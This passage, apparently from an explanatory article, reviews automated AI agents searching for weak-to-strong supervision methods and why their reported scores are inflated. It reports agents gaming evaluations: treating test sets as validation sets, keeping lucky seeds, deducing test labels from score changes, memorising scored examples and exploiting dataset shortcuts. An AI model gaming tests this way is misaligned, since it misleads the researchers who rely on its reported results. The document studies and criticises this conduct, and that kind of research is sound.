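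The agents reached 0.97 after five more days (800 hours of combined work), at a cost of about $18,000. The researchers had given each agent a different, loosely worded starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score.

Both chat scores combine the in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests, so it is unclear from the 0.97 how much of the gain came from unfamiliar data. A score of 0.97 means that the student almost matched a strong model trained on gold labels, but the agents had used these tests many times during the search.

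### Correcting labels, and favouring consistent ones

Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods the agents found, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93, but not the one that scored 0.97. Two of the five show what the agents exploited.

The first, which scored 0.78, corrects the weak labels by estimating when the supervisor is likely to be wrong:

1. Before any training, ask the strong model which response is better, using several wordings and both orders of the responses. Record how strongly it favours one.
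2. For each pair, note how confident the supervisor is, how stable the strong model's answer is, and whether the two models agree.
3. Use these features to estimate how often the supervisor is right on pairs of that kind.
4. Combine this estimate with the strong model's opinion, using Bayes' rule, to get a new probability for each label.
5. Train the student on the new labels, use its predictions to improve the estimates, and correct the labels again. Do this twice.

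Suppose the strong model gives response A a probability of 0.7, but the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right on 60% of such pairs, the new probability of A is

$$\frac{0.7\times0.4}{0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0.6}\approx0.61$$

and the label changes from B to A. If the supervisor is right on 90% of such pairs, the new probability is 0.21 and the label stays with B. In general, the label changes sides only when the strong model's probability for its own choice is higher than the supervisor's estimated reliability. A strong model that gave A only 0.52 would change very few labels.

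The second method, which scored 0.93, favours judgements that stay the same when the two responses swap places:

1. Show the strong model each pair in both orders. Without using labels, search its hidden states for a pattern that reverses when the order does. This gives a probe that separates the two responses.
2. The probe cannot tell which side means "better", so choose the side that agrees with most of the weak labels.
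3. Give pairs a high weight where the probe and the weak label agree confidently, and a very low one where they disagree. Draw a new training set using these weights.
4. Train the student for one pass on the new set.
5. Make small random changes to the student's added weights, and move towards those that make its predictions more confident and more consistent when the responses swap places. This step uses no labels.
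6. Repeat with 16 random seeds and average the students' predictions, leaving out the most extreme.

Averaging many models usually improves accuracy on its own, so a fair ceiling for this method would average 16 models trained on gold labels.

Step 5 would also work differently on the reward models that Le and colleagues trained. The agents' students read both responses together, so their answers can depend on the order. A Bradley–Terry reward model scores each response separately, so swapping them always turns a probability of *p* into 1 − *p*. This makes every such model consistent, so step 5 would reward only confidence. The method may therefore need redesigning for the most common kind of reward model, even with the same preference data.

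### Results on other tasks and a larger system

Wen and colleagues applied two methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding. They allowed themselves to adjust a method's settings but not to add or remove parts. Anthropic's announcement gives most of the figures.

| Test | Best method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences, used in the search | 0.97 | Not reported |
| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.75 |
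| Coding | 0.47 | Made results worse |

The best method kept almost all of its PGR on mathematics and about half on coding, where it was still twice as good as the best human-tuned method. This is strong evidence that the search found a method that generalises beyond chat data. But all three tasks used the same models, so these results don't show whether the methods work with others. A developer without gold labels might also tune the settings less well.

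Wen and colleagues think the second method failed because it relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgements, which were much less accurate on coding than on mathematics. They do not say which method this was, but the explanation would fit the label-correction method.

They also tried label correction on Claude Sonnet 4, using helpfulness preferences and Anthropic's production training infrastructure. The best version raised the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but the technical account says it used label correction, which had scored 0.78. If the technical account is right, nobody has reported a production test of the method that scored 0.97.

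The trial failed because the untrained model had only weak preferences between the responses, so the method had little basis for changing labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked the model in the wrong way. They had it answer with a single letter, and did not try letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities it gave to whole responses. The trial also changed the model, the data and the training system all at once, so we can't tell from its result which change mattered.

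Their broader explanation is that the agents' methods exploit features of particular models and datasets, and work elsewhere only if those features are present. Methods that work on small models may therefore fail on larger ones. The reverse is also possible, since ideas involving reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed on the small models but might work on larger ones.

### Why the winning score is too high

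Choosing the method with the highest score tends to overstate how good it is, even if nobody cheats. If we tested 150 equally good methods on the 915 pairs of HelpSteer3, the highest score would be about 2.7 points above the average by chance, given the earlier estimate of the noise in comparing two models. In the Llama run, where the supervisor was 5.3 points below the ceiling, that would add about 0.5 to PGR. The effect on Wen and colleagues' scores should be smaller, because they chose models with a large gap between supervisor and ceiling. Selection also cannot explain the 0.94 on mathematics, because that task was not used to choose the method.

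The agents could submit unlimited predictions, which turned the test sets into validation sets. Some agents trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best by chance and used it to train the next one. Others worked out individual test labels from changes in the score. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

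Other studies of research agents have found the same problems. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which agents' medal rates in machine learning competitions would have been 9 to 13 points higher if they had chosen their final entries by test score instead of validation score. It attributes the gap partly to using one validation set for both the search and the final choice, and adds that a lucky data split can let a worse solution win. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), one agent memorised the examples that determined its score. After the researchers told the agents about a held-out split, the memorising stopped and that agent's apparent lead over another disappeared.

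Shortcuts in the data are harder to catch. On mathematics and coding, the agents found patterns in how the datasets had been built that predicted the labels without the weak supervisor. Wen and colleagues disqualified these entries, but some of the shortcuts also worked on the out-of-distribution tests because the harder problems contained the same patterns. The researchers therefore ran the search on chat preferences and kept mathematics and coding for testing transfer.

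### When reusing a test set does little harm

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give a reason not to dismiss every result from a reused test set. If the final model is one of *M* possibilities fixed before anyone sees the *n* test examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every measured accuracy is within this distance of the true one:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

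With 915 pairs and δ at 5%, the limit is 4.5 points for one model and 6.9 points for 150 models. It grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models.

Bertran and colleagues had an agent search for good models using a validation set. A second agent then tried to reproduce the result from only the training data and a description of at most 32 tokens. The second agent largely succeeded across eight datasets, including Anthropic's preference data. Such a short description cannot carry much information about individual validation examples, so most of the improvement cannot have come from overfitting to them.

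The result changed when the agents had access to the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data. These gains disappeared when another agent reproduced the method from a short description, so reproduction is a useful check for this kind of overfitting.

However, the fresh data came from the same distribution as the validation data. A shortcut such as "prefer the longer response" can also be described in a few words, and would pass the check on any dataset where it works. A short method may therefore avoid overfitting to particular examples but still fail on another dataset.

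### Keep whole datasets untouched

Researchers should set aside entire datasets, including their validation splits, until every part of the method is fixed. Testing on a held-out part of a dataset they have already used can reveal memorised examples, but that part will usually contain the same shortcuts as the rest. If they change the method because of a result on the set-aside data, they need new data for the next test.

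Burns and colleagues (2023) followed part of this rule. They repeatedly checked students against gold labels while developing their methods, but held out GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks. Holding out a model tests whether a method depends on the student's size.

It also helps to choose the method on several datasets. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave similar agents the different problem of reducing ten faults, such as deception and giving in to harmful requests, in small language models. The agents had to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once. Their score was a geometric mean that fell to zero if results on any benchmark failed to improve. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

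The paper on the same study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), tests what happens when a team uses only one benchmark in its search. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the text it is processing. Its best method closed 71% of the distance to a perfect score on the benchmark used in the search. On two other benchmarks, it closed 2% of the distance and widened it by 12%. Three more teams worked on harmful requests, each with a different benchmark. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark, but the average change on unseen benchmarks was close to zero.

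Chen and colleagues used the unseen benchmark to choose which leading method to examine further, and from then on treated it as a validation set. Their final test was Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations, and they did not use its results to select anything.

In a small comparison on two faults, most of the improvement on Petri came from moving from the bottom to the middle of the agents' ranking of methods. For deception, where lower scores are safer, a method near the bottom scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. With only four methods per fault, this result is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to put much effort into gaining the last few points on the benchmarks used in a search.

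Le and colleagues chose the anchoring weight, λ, on one setting, Llama trained on HelpSteer3, and kept the same value for the others. The other settings are therefore a fairer test of anchoring.

Excluding the two transfers from the setting used to choose λ reduces anchoring's average lead over plain training from 1.0 points to 0.65. Some of that drop may be unrelated to tuning, because the plain student transferred unusually badly from HelpSteer3. The smaller figure is still a better guide to what a developer should expect from the published λ on new data, but it is harder to distinguish from noise.

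Even when λ is fixed, researchers may still have chosen the form of the penalty, or the layer it applies to, after seeing which version did well on their datasets. Testing once on a seventh dataset, with every choice already fixed, would provide better evidence about anchoring as a whole.

### Human supervisors instead of small models

All these searches for weak-to-strong methods used a small model as the supervisor. Human supervision differs from this in the two ways described at the start (easier copying of human errors, and abilities missing from the pretraining text). Burns and colleagues also note that people may make different kinds of errors from small models, and that future models may generalise differently from today's.

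Human-level examples in the pretraining text, which Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage, matter especially for the agents' methods. Burns and colleagues conjecture that this leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompting works best on tasks that resemble the pretraining text. Label correction starts by prompting the strong model, so it could look better on chat and mathematics than it would on a task that no human has ever done well.

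Burns and colleagues partly addressed this concern by using AlexNet, an older image network, to supervise models pretrained on images without labels. The students far surpassed AlexNet, so weak supervision can bring out abilities that a model did not learn from labelled examples. But the pretraining images could still have shown the kinds of object that the students later had to recognise.

Yao and colleagues tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during language model pretraining and found further evidence that pretraining matters. Students began to surpass their supervisors only after enough pretraining, and did so abruptly. This suggests that a method that works on one strong model could fail on another whose pretraining did not give it the necessary features, though it does not show that the models had to see people performing the same task.

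To address the concern about human errors, Burns and colleagues propose having young schoolchildren label data for today's strongest models and checking whether the results resemble those with small models as supervisors. They also propose using reinforcement learning to train an assistant against a student reward model with a high PGR, to see whether the reward model still works when the assistant is trained to maximise the score it gives.

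Neither experiment would supply gold labels for tasks that people cannot judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that researchers cannot measure alignment directly, so they must rely on substitutes such as honesty tests. If they misjudge what the results imply, they can make systematic errors that nobody notices. Anthropic hopes that weak-to-strong methods which work across many domains could train AI agents to evaluate research that is hard to verify. Developers could test such methods on untouched datasets with known answers, but they could not run the same test on questions whose answers nobody can check.
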